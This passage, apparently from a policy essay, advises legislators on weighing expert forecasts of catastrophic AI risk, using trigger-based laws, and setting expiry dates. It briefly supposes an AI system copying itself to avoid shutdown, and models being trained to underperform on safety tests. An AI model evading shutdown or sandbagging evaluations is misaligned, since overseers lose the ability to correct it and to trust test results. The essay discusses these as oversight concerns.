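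Safety measures can also delay useful things, such as new medicines. If the measure held back $50 billion of benefits, its total cost would be $60 billion and its break-even point 6%, so a 4.5% risk would no longer justify it. The measure might also raise the risk it was meant to cut. If it had a 70% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 30% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut would be only 4%, and a $10 billion measure would break even at 2.5%. The calculation also leaves out who pays, although a cost that falls on a few small companies may be harder to defend than the same cost spread across the country.

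The most fundamental problem is that the experts may be wrong about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute both the chains of events that could lead to one and the probability of each step. If the experts have the wrong chains of events in mind, the truth may lie outside everyone's range, as the Olympiad result nearly did. One response is to prefer measures that do reasonably well whichever expert is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader pointed out that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report serious incidents might meet both standards, since it is cheap and would give later committees better evidence. It wouldn't be enough by itself if the risk were 20%.

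### Which witness deserves more weight

A committee that has to choose between witnesses should start with any results from tests of their judgment. Good answers to seed questions, which have answers that can be checked, are a reason to trust a witness's ranges on similar subjects, but little reason to trust their ranges on the risk of extinction.

A witness's reasons also deserve weight if they hold up against objections. Staff can send each witness the best objection to her argument and publish her reply. In 2025, for example, a witness might have based an AI forecast on how slowly mathematicians had solved the Millennium Prize Problems. Staff could have asked her why the record of human mathematicians should apply to AI. A good answer or a revised estimate would have earned her more trust than repeating the record.

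Relevant evidence usually covers only part of a question. An engineer who has tested a model's safeguards knows a lot about how often they fail, but may know little about whether a terrorist could use the output that gets through. The committee can rely on her for the first estimate and on a biologist for the second.

Witnesses who share sources or belong to the same circle add less than their number suggests. If *n* people are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

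*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten witnesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent witnesses. Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of extinction, but members can ask where the witnesses have worked together, who funds them, and which reports they all rely on. Members should also be wary when a witness says that most colleagues agree with her, because in the tournament, the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk overestimated how high other people's estimates were.

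Testimony against a witness's interest can also deserve extra weight, for the reasons given in the section on interests. Fame is a poor guide, as Musk's forecast for 2025 shows, and so is certainty. According to Axios, Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. To reach that figure from even odds, he would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. A member should ask him what that evidence is.

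The institute also found little difference between experts from different professional groups. It compared the answers that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave to its panel's early questions about AI progress, two groups at a time. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. Industry staff might still differ from the others on questions about catastrophe, or when they speak in public and their employer is named.

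### Triggers and expiry dates

When experts stay divided, a legislature can pass a law that takes effect only if a specified, observable event happens. One reason for this flexibility comes from Ethan Mollick, who told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody can predict all of AI's harms in advance, so governments need to watch the technology closely and respond fast.

For example, a law could require the $10 billion measure once a government laboratory finds that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown without human help. Suppose a member puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, too low to justify the measure, and thinks this finding is eight times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After the finding, her estimate should be about 3.9%, and she should support the measure. The expert who starts at 0.1% would rise only to 0.8%, and would need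 a finding about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to support it. Members can ask each witness what finding would be strong enough to change their position, then base the law on findings that would persuade people on both sides.

A danger may arrive without setting off a trigger. Companies that would face new rules also have a reason to delay a test or to train a model to do badly on it, so an independent laboratory should choose when to test. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support forecasting AI milestones, warn that success on exams is weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. A law should therefore use tests that resemble the danger, and probably more than one.

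METR's figure can also change quickly. In spring 2026 it doubled in under three weeks, when METR added a single new model. An agency that began writing rules only after such a jump would be months behind, so lawmakers should make sure the rules are written, the money is set aside and the staff are hired before anything triggers the law.

AI companies already set their own thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul and that companies have since published safety frameworks. Lawmakers could borrow from these frameworks, but a company can rewrite its own threshold when a new model approaches it, whereas changing a threshold set in law takes a public vote.

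The alternative is to act at once and make the law expire unless the legislature renews it. This suits measures that are cheap to start and easy to undo. The expiry date forces members to look at new evidence and may prompt someone to collect it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when the Price-Anderson Act came up for renewal. But companies may put off complying if they expect the law to lapse, and opponents can end it just by blocking the renewal vote.

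Legislators can set a law to expire after useful forecasts come due. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A law that expired at the end of 2031 would give members time to see those results. It could also require everyone who testifies for or against it to submit dated forecasts, which staff would score before the renewal vote.

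The legislature also has to decide what happens if it can't agree in time. A law that guards against irreversible harm should probably continue until members vote to end it, but one that could itself do lasting damage, for example by driving small companies out of business, should lapse.
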